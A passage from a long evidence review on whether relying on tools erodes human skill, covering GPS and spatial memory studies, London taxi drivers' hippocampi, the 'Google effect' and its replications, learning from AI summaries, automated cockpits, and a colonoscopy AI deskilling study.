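Several experiments have tested what people learn about a route while an app guides them. In a 2008 study by Ishikawa and colleagues, which Dahmani and Bohbot describe, people walked six routes in a real neighbourhood. Some used GPS, some used a paper map, and some had first walked each route with an experimenter. At the end of each route they pointed towards the start and drew the route's shape. The GPS group did both less accurately than the experimenter-guided group.

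In a 2012 experiment by Münzer and colleagues, people with turn-by-turn guidance made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or a compass, but learned less about the layout of the area.

In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) reviewed six experiments that compared what people learned with and without GPS. The GPS group did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. In one of the two experiments where the GPS group did better, people could keep using GPS during the test, so it measured aided performance. In the other, GPS users drew more paths on their maps but remembered no more landmarks. Following GPS directions often leaves people knowing less about a place, but how much less depends on what they would have used instead.

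A driver who follows GPS and still doesn't know where the station is has failed to gain knowledge, but that doesn't show she has lost an ability. She might learn where it is in an afternoon with her phone switched off. To find out whether GPS has damaged her ability to learn routes, researchers would have to take her somewhere new without it and compare how well she learns them with how well she used to.

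### Fifty drivers in a virtual maze

Dahmani and Bohbot came closer to answering this question than earlier researchers. They tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and interviewed them in detail to estimate how many hours they had used GPS in their lives. The participants then explored two virtual mazes without guidance.

In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform surrounded by mountains, trees and pyramids. The paths appeared in pairs, with an object at the end of one path in each pair. People could learn that an object was "a bit to the right of the pyramids", which is the beginning of a map, or they could learn to go left when they saw the pyramids. The researchers then paired the paths differently but left the objects where they were. People who had learned a map could still find the objects, while those who had learned "go left" often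 chose the wrong path. After the other maze, which had eight paths, people drew a map and explained how they had found the objects.

The table shows how maze performance related to GPS use. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and a negative number here means heavier GPS users did worse. The last column covers 13 people who returned about three years later, and relates their GPS use since the first visit to the change in their scores. An asterisk marks results the researchers counted as statistically significant.

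| Measure | Lifetime GPS use (50 people) | GPS use since first visit (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First test with new pairs | −0.22* | +0.05 |
| Second test with new pairs | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Map drawing | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Use of a mapping strategy | −0.20* | −0.27 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

Among the 50 drivers, those who had used GPS more drew poorer maps and noticed fewer landmarks. These links were weak, since the squared correlations show that lifetime GPS use accounted for at most 7% of the differences between people on any of these measures. Heavy users also learned both mazes as quickly as light users did.

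Some of the difference may come from habit, since people could solve either maze by learning the turns, without trying to make a map. Dahmani and Bohbot looked separately at the 17 people who had chosen to use a map. Among them, heavier GPS users noticed fewer landmarks, but no other link was statistically significant. With only 17 people, it is unclear whether the heavy users had lost any ability.

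### What 13 people can show

The follow-up matters because it compared people's scores with their own earlier ones. But the researchers hadn't planned it when they began the original study, and most of the original participants had moved away or couldn't be reached.

With 13 people, one or two unusual participants can create a correlation or hide one. The paper gives a plausible range of −0.91 to −0.10 for its strongest result, which covers everything from a nearly perfect link to a negligible one. For map drawing, the usual textbook formula gives a range of about −0.85 to +0.12, which includes no link at all. (The paper used a different method and got a narrower range.)

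The two parts of the study also gave different results for the maze with 12 paths. Of the two tests with new pairs, lifetime GPS use was related only to the first, and GPS use between visits only to the second. The researchers suggest that the tests might differ because the second also measures whether people learn from their mistakes, but this doesn't explain why the pattern reversed.

A correlation between GPS use and change in performance also doesn't show that anybody got worse, since the heaviest GPS users might only have improved less than the others. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions because the correlations could be spurious. The follow-up is a good reason to run a larger study, but it doesn't establish that GPS causes decline.

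### Do poor navigators just use GPS more?

People who have always got lost easily will probably use navigation apps more than others do and perform worse in a virtual maze. Researchers who tested people only once would therefore find that heavy users navigate badly, even if the apps had done them no harm. This is reverse causation, in which poor navigation leads to app use, and surveys of people who use AI heavily have the same problem.

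Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule out the possibility that poor navigators were using GPS to compensate. They had people rate their own sense of direction on a questionnaire, expecting that if this were happening, people who used GPS more would rate themselves lower. They found no such link with lifetime hours of use (r = 0.07), and concluded that GPS use had probably caused heavier users' poorer spatial memory.

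This argument works only if people know how well they navigate, and these participants apparently didn't. Their self-ratings had no significant relationship with performance in the maze with eight paths. In the other maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the tests with new pairs. Someone could therefore have been poor at making mental maps, used GPS often because trips without it went badly, and still given themselves an average rating. A better check would be to measure people's ability first and see whether it predicted how much they later used GPS.

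People who feel less capable of navigating seem to depend more on GPS. He and Hegarty (2020), in *How anxiety and growth mindset are linked to navigation ability*, gave questionnaires to groups of 123 and 150 people. Those who felt more anxious about finding their way relied more on GPS, and this reliance helped to account statistically for the link between anxiety and a poor self-rated sense of direction. One interpretation is a vicious circle in which anxious people turn to GPS, get less practice and become worse navigators. But the questionnaires couldn't establish which came first, and they measured self-rated rather than actual ability.

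Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, replicated the link with anxiety in 249 people and asked what they used GPS for. The most common use was checking journey times and traffic, which even a perfect mental map can't supply. They also reported using GPS less in places they knew. People who rated their sense of direction as poor relied on GPS more for turn-by-turn directions (r = −0.46), but sense of direction had no significant link with checking traffic.

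The researchers also gave 61 of these people an objective test, in which they followed set routes through a virtual campus, then pointed towards buildings they couldn't see and placed them on a blank map. People who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (r = −0.34). Those who reported using turn-by-turn directions more also tended to do worse, but this link was weaker and not statistically significant (r = −0.23). If lack of practice were the cause, performance should be linked to use at least as strongly as to felt dependence. The results therefore lean slightly towards reverse causation, in which people with a poor sense of direction come to depend on GPS, but with only 61 people the two correlations are too close to tell apart. Topete and colleagues say they can't determine the direction of cause from their data.

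Older drivers' use of GPS seems to be related more to their confidence in their sense of direction than to their ability. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, studied 895 people aged 65 and over. Frequent GPS users rated their own orientation lower but did no worse on tests of it. These people had learned to navigate long before GPS became common, so the result is reassuring about deskilling, but only mildly, because nearly nine in ten of the users said they used GPS rarely or for some journeys. Among people who scored poorly at wayfinding, those with GPS drove about 6,400 miles a year and those without it about 5,000, so GPS may help some people to keep driving.

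Younger adults might instead fail to develop the skill. *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?* (He, Protzko and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,065 adults of all ages, with results consistent with that concern. However, the survey relied on people's own ratings, and younger adults have also generally been driving and travelling alone for less time than older ones.

### Larger samples and longer periods

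A meta-analysis of 18 studies by Miola and colleagues found that more GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of an environment (r = −0.18) and a poorer self-rated sense of direction (r = −0.25). The first figure combines experiments in which people used GPS while learning a place with surveys of everyday GPS use, so it doesn't show whether people had failed to learn one route or had become worse at learning routes in general. GPS use had no clear link with wayfinding (r = 0.07), but most of those studies tested people while they were using GPS, so they provide little evidence about unaided performance. The reviewers judged that about 69% of the studies they examined had a moderate or high risk of bias.

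The largest test of unaided wayfinding found no significant link between performance and reliance on GPS. For *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) had more than 800 Americans play Sea Hero Quest, a game in which people study a map, then steer a boat to a series of checkpoints without it. Scores on the game predict how well people find their way in real cities. The researchers measured reliance with a slightly shortened version of one of Dahmani and Bohbot's questionnaires, and their sample was easily large enough to detect a link as strong as the one in the Montreal mazes.

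Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, also found that dependence on GPS was unrelated to accuracy or speed. They showed 108 Chinese students a building in a three-dimensional street view and asked them to find it on a rotated map. Students who depended more on GPS looked at more points before finding the building, but this link was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The meta-analysis nevertheless lists the study among those with a negative result.

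These tests may have produced different results because they require different skills. In both Sea Hero Quest and the Chinese study, people saw an overview of the place before navigating it. In the Montreal mazes and on the virtual campus, they had to build the overview themselves from what they saw at ground level, which is the part of navigation that turn-by-turn guidance makes unnecessary. GPS might weaken the ability to make a mental map without affecting the ability to use one. That would fit most of these results, though the studies were not designed to test it.

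Two other studies covered longer use. In 2019 Ishikawa found that people who had used in-car navigation more over the years were worse at finding their way, even after allowing for their self-rated sense of direction and their scores on other spatial tests. Allowing for both makes reverse causation less likely than allowing for self-ratings alone, but Topete and colleagues point out that the navigation test had only three trials. In an experiment by Fajnerová and colleagues, people wore glasses that displayed GPS directions for about three hours a week. After three months, the glasses had no significant effect on their wayfinding or their judgement of directions. Reverse causation is less of a concern here because the researchers controlled who used the glasses. But Miola and colleagues rated the experiment as having a high risk of bias, and about 40 hours of use is little compared with years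 of daily driving.

### London taxi drivers and the hippocampus

People who fear that GPS damages the brain often cite London's taxi drivers. To get a licence, they have to memorise about 25,000 streets, which usually takes three or four years. In *Navigation-related structural change in the hippocampi of taxi drivers* (2000), Eleanor Maguire and colleagues scanned 16 of them. The back of the drivers' hippocampus was larger than in other people, and the front was smaller. Both differences were greater in those who had driven a taxi for longer.

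People with an unusual hippocampus might have been more likely to become taxi drivers, which would again be reverse causation. Katherine Woollett and Maguire tested this in 2011 by following 79 trainees from the start of their training. Those who later qualified did not differ from the others at the outset, but by the time they qualified, the back of the hippocampus had grown. It had not grown in trainees who failed or in people who never trained. The study shows that intensive navigation can change an adult's brain, and research on GPS mostly lacks this kind of before-and-after evidence.

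The change came with weaker memory for new visual information. Newly qualified drivers were worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory than people who had never trained as taxi drivers. An earlier comparison found the same weakness in experienced taxi drivers but not in bus drivers, who drive through the same traffic on fixed routes. A study of retired taxi drivers suggested that both effects partly reverse when people stop driving taxis. The retired drivers had less tissue at the back of the hippocampus than working drivers and did somewhat better on tests of new visual memories, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

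Evidence that navigating makes the hippocampus grow doesn't show that using GPS makes it shrink. An ordinary driver has never had the taxi driver's extra growth, so she can't lose it. The retired taxi drivers seemed to be moving back towards the average, not falling below it. An ordinary driver with a phone also still finds her way around shops and offices, and she uses the app less in places she knows. The hippocampus has other functions too, such as remembering events, so a driver who never plans a route still uses it.

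In a 2017 brain-scanning study by Javadi and colleagues, people moving through a film simulation of a city had less activity in the hippocampus when they received instructions at each junction than when they chose the way themselves. However, lower activity during a journey isn't evidence of lasting shrinkage. Dahmani and Bohbot didn't scan their drivers' brains, and they called for research on whether long-term GPS use affects the hippocampus.

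## Do search engines change what people remember and think they know?

People who rely on a search engine may learn fewer facts, much as drivers who follow a navigation app often learn less about the places they pass through. The best-known evidence is the four experiments in *Google Effects on Memory*, a 2011 *Science* paper by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. The "Google effect" usually means that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up. Later attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results.

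### Four experiments with trivia

In the first experiment, students answered easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was red or blue. People do this more slowly when the word's meaning distracts them. After hard questions, students took about 712 milliseconds for computer-related words such as "Google" and 591 for other words. The gap was smaller after easy questions. Sparrow and colleagues inferred that students who didn't know an answer had started thinking about computers.

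The other three experiments tested memory. In one, people typed 40 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain," into a computer. Half the people believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. The researchers also told some people in each half to try to remember the statements. Everyone then wrote down as many as they could. People who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled more, but being told to remember made no significant difference.

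In the next experiment, the computer displayed a message after each statement that the statement had been erased, saved, or saved in a named folder. People later recognised slightly more of the erased statements (about 93%) than of the saved ones (between 85% and 88%). In the last experiment, the computer saved every statement in one of six folders with dull names such as "Facts" and "Data". People recalled the right folder for 49% of the statements, but only 23% of the statements themselves.

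Sparrow and colleagues concluded that people remember where to find information better than the information itself. But the folder test was easier. People had to recall the statements without help, but they got a hint when recalling the folders, such as being asked where the statement about the ostrich was. With six folders, they would also have been right about 17% of the time by guessing.

None of the four experiments involved using the internet. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that people might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. If so, people were forgetting information they had stored elsewhere long before search engines existed.

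### Is a search engine like a forgetful person's spouse?

Wegner proposed in 1985 that people who spend a lot of time together develop a transactive memory, a shared system in which each person remembers some things and knows what the others remember. No one has to remember everything, as long as they all know whom to ask. In a couple, for example, one partner may keep track of when the car needs servicing and the other of the children's shoe sizes. If the second partner learns something new about the car, they tell the first.

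In 1991, Wegner and two colleagues asked pairs of people to memorise information together. Dating couples remembered more than pairs of strangers, presumably because they already knew who would remember what. But when the researchers told each person which topics to remember, couples did worse than strangers, perhaps because the instructions disrupted the system they already had.

Sparrow and colleagues suggested that the internet had become a memory partner of this kind. Some researchers object that a person and a search engine don't exchange information the way two people do. A wife can remind her husband of something he didn't think to ask about, and each keeps track of what the other knows. These researchers see a search engine as closer to a very large reference book. Under either view, people would remember less of what they save, so the experiments can't settle the dispute.

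### Which results could other researchers repeat?

In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from the two journals. Thirteen gave a significant result in the same direction as the original, but the experiment with coloured words did not. Its original effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.37 in 69 people. In the replication, the effect was 0.05 in 234 people, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

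Sparrow and her co-authors didn't answer requests for their materials before the replication, but afterwards they pointed out several differences between the two studies. In the original, for example, students had to remember a new six-digit number for each word, whereas in the replication they kept the same number throughout. Camerer and colleagues thought it implausible that this had changed the result, but couldn't rule it out.

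Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, tried again in Germany with a new number for each word and replaced dated words such as "Altavista" with newer ones such as "WhatsApp". After hard questions, the 89 people in his analysis took 821 milliseconds on internet words and 825 on others. The results were about five times more likely if the effect didn't exist than if it did. After two failed attempts to find the effect, there is little reason to believe that hard questions make people think of computers.

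Neither replication tested memory for saved information. Camerer and colleagues' rule was to repeat a paper's first experiment that reported a significant effect, which in this case was the one with coloured words. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an online record of replications, lists one failed replication of the paper and no successful ones, so a reader could easily assume that the memory findings had failed to replicate too.

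In *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, Schooler and Storm (2021) first let people practise with a computer that either saved files reliably or didn't. People who had seen it work remembered saved statements less well than deleted ones, while those who had seen it fail showed no such difference. A second experiment, using a reliable computer and trivia on ten topics, found the same effect. The effect may well be common in daily life, since most people have seen their phones find things thousands of times. But because it depended on having seen the computer work, the results also mean that people don't stop memorising just because a device is nearby.

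The meta-analysis *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) adds little evidence about whether people forget what they can look up, because the studies it pooled measured very different things. One compared reading on a screen with reading on paper. The meta-analysis covered 35 studies from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect, but individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations.

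### Why people remember less of what they save

The simplest explanation is that people try less hard to learn something when they expect to have it in front of them later. Kelly and Risko (2022), in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, tested this in two experiments with 90 and 110 people. Participants typed lists of 20 words, spending as long as they liked on each word, and then had to reproduce them. They could look at what they had typed for the first three lists but not for the fourth, and the researchers warned only half the participants of this before they studied the fourth list.

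| Result for the fourth list | Expected to see the list | Warned they wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled, first experiment | 24% | 47% |
| Words recalled, second experiment | 26% | 43% |
| Reported a memory strategy, first experiment | 40% | 82% |
| Reported a memory strategy, second experiment | 27% | 55% |
| Change in study time per word, first experiment | −0.01 seconds | +0.76 seconds |
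| Change in study time per word, second experiment | −0.11 seconds | +0.53 seconds |

People who expected to see the list recalled far fewer words in both experiments, by 1.10 and 0.71 standard deviations. They were also less likely to use a strategy, such as making up a story that linked the words. Differences in strategy accounted statistically for 45% of the effect on recall in the first experiment and 37% in the second, and changes in study time for about a quarter. Reduced effort therefore explains part of the effect but perhaps not all of it, and Kelly and Risko suggest that the surprise of losing the list may also have made the words harder to remember.

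People could still memorise words after relying on the list for three rounds. Those who knew they would have to manage without it changed how they studied and recalled nearly twice as many words as the others in the first experiment. The others recalled fewer because they hadn't tried to learn the words. But three short lists can't show whether someone who hardly ever memorises anything for ten years would get worse at it through lack of practice.

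The harm to memory also depends on how researchers test it. *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?* (Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments in which people only had to recognise words they had studied. Expecting to have the list did little harm to recognition, but it often lowers unaided recall by 0.8 standard deviations or more. People who forget how to write Chinese characters can still read them, and people who look facts up may similarly recognise many that they can't recall. Earlier studies also found that people who expected to have a list still remembered its general theme.

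Children seem to respond as adults do. *Cognitive offloading reduces internal memory processing* (2026) reports that 10- and 11-year-olds who expected to have a written list recalled fewer words without it, and used fewer strategies, than children who relied on their own memory. When everyone could use the list, the children did as well as the adults. A teacher who saw only the aided scores could not tell how much less the children could remember alone. This problem may be common, because *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading* (2026) found that offloading makes people's scores on memory tasks more alike.

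Saving information can also help people remember other things. In three experiments by Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone, people studied one computer file and then another. They remembered the second file better if they had been able to save the first, probably because they could stop thinking about the first. As with the Google effect, this didn't happen when the computer seemed unreliable. Someone who saves one thing and then learns another may therefore end up knowing as much as before, but about different things, and whether that is a loss depends on what they learn instead.

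### One search leads to another

Searching may also make people less inclined to try their own memory. In *Using the Internet to access information inflates future use of the Internet*, Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017) had people answer hard trivia questions, with some required to use Google and others required to rely on memory. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose whether to search. Those who had used Google were more likely to use it again, and they turned to it sooner. About 30% of them didn't try to answer even one of the easier questions from memory.

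The experiment measured a choice, so it is evidence about people's disposition to think rather than what they know. Those who searched for everything may have known many of the answers. But recalling a fact helps people remember it, so if the habit lasted, they would miss a lot of practice. In an article from UC Santa Cruz, Storm says that people who get used to Google retrieve information from memory less often and lose the chance to build "deeper, higher-level learning structures". That is plausible, but this experiment tested people only minutes after their first searches. They may also have kept using Google because they had just been told to.

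### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil report nine experiments on whether searching online makes people think they know more than they do. In a typical experiment, some people searched for answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without searching. Both groups then rated how well they could explain topics unrelated to those questions, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The people who had searched rated themselves higher.

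To check that people weren't rating how well they could answer with a search engine, the researchers told them to assume they had no outside help. Those who had searched still rated themselves more highly. They were also more confident than people who read the same text without searching for it, so having read good explanations could not fully account for the difference. Ratings rose even when the search produced no useful results. Something about the act of searching seems to make people feel knowledgeable. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) later also found that people who searched for explanations were more confident than people who only read them.

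In *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, Adrian Ward (2021) found a similar effect with facts. Across eight experiments, people who answered general knowledge questions with Google became more confident in their own memory than people who answered alone. They also expected to do better on a future quiz without the internet, and these predictions were too optimistic. The effect disappeared when Ward made the search results slow to load. One explanation is that an answer that appears almost at once feels like a memory, while a delay reminds people that it is coming from the internet.

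Access to the internet doesn't always make people feel they know more, however. In an experiment by Ferguson, McLean and Risko (2015), about 100 people said whether they knew the answers to general knowledge questions. When they could look up the answers they didn't know, they were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know. People who can search online may be less willing to guess before they search and more confident in their memory afterwards.

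These studies measured confidence soon after a search, so they don't show that years of searching make people permanently overconfident. But even brief overconfidence can do harm. For example, a student who has just looked up the answers to practice questions may decide she knows the material and stop revising too soon.

### Learning from AI summaries and from web links

Someone using a traditional search engine has to choose which pages to open, compare them and work out what matters, while an AI assistant can do all of this for them. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) compared the two in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search*, which reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. In one, people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time searching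 and felt they had learned less. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like other people's.

ChatGPT might simply have given its users less information, so in another experiment the researchers gave both groups the same facts, either in a single AI summary or spread over several web pages. People who read the summary still reported shallower knowledge and wrote sparser advice. Other people, who weren't told how the writers had learned about the subject, found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful and were less likely to say they would follow it.

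The version with matched facts is good evidence that how people get information affects what they do with it, but weaker evidence about how much they know. People may write short advice because they know little, or because they feel less invested in the task, as those who used AI said they did. A test of the facts some weeks later would distinguish between these two explanations better than advice written straight after the search.

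Web search looks good in this research because it was compared with AI summaries. Studies of the Google effect instead compared being able to look things up with having to rely on memory, and people who could look things up did worse. So someone who switches from searching to asking an AI assistant may learn less, while someone who would otherwise not have looked into the subject may learn more by asking.

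### Why judgement depends on what people know

These experiments measured what people recalled or recognised, whether they chose to search, how much they thought they knew and what advice they wrote. None tested whether people had become worse at reasoning. A person could do badly on all of these measures and still be as good as ever at solving an unfamiliar puzzle.

Missing knowledge can nevertheless worsen someone's judgement. Suppose someone reads that Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo caused the French Revolution. A reader who knows that the Revolution began in 1789 and that Waterloo was in 1815 will see at once that this is impossible. A reader who knows neither date could look both up in seconds, but has no particular reason to. She may reason just as well as the first reader, but has nothing to compare the claim with. LaCour's students had the same advantage as the first reader when the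 calculator showed a grandmother's age as 114, because they knew roughly how old grandmothers are.

Knowledge also helps people make sense of what they read. In a 1988 study by Recht and Leslie, 64 American schoolchildren read an account of half an inning of baseball, then re-enacted and summarised it. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball did better than good readers who knew little. The children who knew the game could tell which events mattered and how one led to another. A reader without such knowledge could look up every unfamiliar term with a search engine, but that would be slow, and she would still have to put the definitions together.

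*Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko and colleagues, 2019) tested more directly whether people notice errors in information they have stored elsewhere. Participants saved lists of words to a computer file, and the researchers secretly added a word to one of the lists. Participants often failed to notice, and some later remembered the added word as one they had saved. Someone who relies on a list because she hasn't learned it can't easily tell when it is wrong. This may be partly why people accept wrong answers from AI assistants.

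People don't always use what they know. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that people rated false statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them before, even when they knew the right answer. One statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. These people needed to stop and think about what they already knew, and more knowledge would not have helped them.

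To test whether years of using search engines have weakened people's reasoning, researchers need questions that don't depend on knowledge of subjects like history or science. Otherwise, people who have learned fewer facts will do worse even if their reasoning is unchanged. Puzzles that supply all the necessary information would avoid this problem, but research on search engines has hardly used them.

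## What happens to experts when automation does part of their work?

Pilots and doctors had to show that they could do their jobs before anyone let them work alone. If they perform badly without automation after years of using it, they are more likely to have lost the skill (deskilling) than never to have learned it (never-skilling). Students who use calculators or search engines, by contrast, may never have learned to manage without them. Automation also usually takes over only part of a pilot's or doctor's work, so studying these experts can help show which parts of a skill survive.

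### Why the operator gets the hard cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where machines control a continuous process. Designers often see the human operator as inefficient and unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator still has to do the tasks that designers don't know how to automate, watch the machine, and take over if it fails.

Bainbridge argued that an expert who spends years monitoring a machine may turn back into a beginner. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, she makes a few adjustments and it settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Taking over from the machine is even harder because something has usually gone wrong by then and the process needs unusual handling.

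Handling an unfamiliar fault takes reasoning as well as manual skill. The operator has to devise a plan from what she knows about the plant, and people find knowledge harder to recall when they seldom use it. She also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who takes over when an alarm sounds has not had that time to prepare.

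Watching the machine is a poor substitute for this practice. Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. One traditional remedy was to make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. But simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so operators also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had learned the job by hand, which later operators would not have.

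Bainbridge argued from examples and did not test whether any operators had got worse. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* later reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and concluded that machines had become faster and more reliable but the same problems remained.

### Can airline pilots still fly without automation?

In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, people learned to fly by instruments and then stopped flying for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but they became much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures. Airline pilots, by contrast, keep flying while computers do much of the work.

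Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots who flew Boeing 747s for American airlines in a simulator, switching off different parts of the automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft with a computer that can navigate a whole route.

In some of the tests, pilots flew by hand, sometimes with a display that showed them which way to steer and sometimes with only the basic instruments. All 16 had practised flying with only the basic instruments during their early training, but only two still did so even sometimes. They still made few serious errors. During the arrival, for example, they strayed off course once in 96 attempts. They had more trouble when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, which happens quickly. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they missed the assigned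 speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 attempts. Casner and colleagues concluded that these skills were a little rusty but mostly intact.

The pilots did worse when they had to keep track of the flight in their heads. In some tests, the researchers took away the navigation computer. In others, they secretly disabled the system that normally warns of instrument faults, then introduced faults.

| Task | Pilots who failed (of 16) |
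|---|---|
| Tune the radio navigation equipment | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |
| Check a faulty altimeter against the others | 5 |
| Check a faulty heading indicator against the others | 6 |

Only one pilot completed all the navigation tasks without an error. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio equipment, but they made mistakes in consulting the chart, working out where they were and deciding what had to happen next. They almost always noticed when an instrument behaved oddly, but they didn't always investigate. When the researchers made every airspeed reading false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until a stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

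Macnamara and colleagues describe these results as major declines in cognitive skills, but the study didn't measure a decline. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. The navigation tasks may be harder than holding a course, so the same pilots might also have made more errors on them at the start of their careers. Three of the 16 didn't report much early training in recognising odd instrument readings, so some of the errors could reflect never-skilling. The 1971 study makes deskilling more plausible, because it found the same split in people who had definitely been proficient four months earlier.

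The pilots' attention may be part of the explanation. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the navigation computer was on, compared with 5% when it was off. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates also keep their skills. But easily distracted pilots might make more errors whether or not they had ever used automation, and it is hard to distinguish between these explanations with only 16 people.

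Other research is less reassuring about hand-flying. Macnamara and colleagues cite several studies, including Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), that raise the concern that pilots who fly more with automation perform worse when it is unavailable. After a rise in near misses and other signs of declining manual skills, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots periodically fly by hand. Casner and colleagues also warned that their own reassuring result might not hold for future pilots if training emphasized these skills less.

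More practice may not help if it covers the wrong things. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures, the same problem Bainbridge saw with simulators.

### Why the difference matters for reasoning

Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight and updating it is "flat-out intellectual work". People do something similar when they reason through a long problem, because they have to remember what they have established, notice what doesn't fit and decide what to do next. An AI assistant can take over that work and leave the user with the more mechanical tasks. An engineer, for example, might let an assistant choose the method and interpret the results while she enters the data and runs the software. Daily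 practice would keep her good at those tasks, but if the pilots are any guide, that would be little evidence of whether she could still choose the method herself.

Even so, the pilots' errors were in a particular skill, and the researchers didn't test whether the pilots had become worse at reasoning about anything other than flying. A pilot who loses track of the aircraft's position might still follow a legal argument as well as ever.

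### Did AI make doctors worse at finding growths in the colon?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the colonoscopy study that Cash and colleagues cited as a possible case of skill decay. It covered 19 endoscopists at four Polish clinics, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648) among patients they examined without the tool.

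The doctors examined those 648 patients without AI because their clinics were taking part in a trial in which the tool switched on or off automatically according to the date. Doctors therefore couldn't save it for difficult patients, which removes one source of bias. Cash and colleagues instead write that doctors had access to the tool for some cases but not others, at random. The researchers themselves later referred to its withdrawal, but the clinics never withdrew it, and the same doctors used it on other days to examine 734 more patients. The trial randomised only who got AI after its introduction, so comparing 28.4% with 22.4% means comparing two periods without randomisation, and other things changed between them.

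The patients also differed between the two periods. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and the doctors found adenomas in 36% of people aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger people. But more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas. The drop in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though they adjusted for age only by whether patients were over or under 60. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody could correct for.

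The number of patients also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, partway through the second period, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might miss more growths, but their total workload may have risen less than these figures suggest because they had stopped doing screening examinations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation could have affected the result.

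The results with AI switched on are a reason to take these explanations seriously. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had done alone before the tool arrived. They might have come to rely on the tool so much that this cancelled out its benefit. Or something else, such as the change in patients, might have lowered the rate on all days.

Budzyń and colleagues also point out that, if the drop is real, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI. Those trials compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it. If using AI on other days had made the second group worse, the tool would look better than it was.

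### Lost skill or lower vigilance?

Even if using AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They still did nearly half of their examinations without the tool, and three months is a short time for people who had been doctors for 27.6 years on average. Research on how unused skills fade gives little reason to expect a large loss in those conditions.

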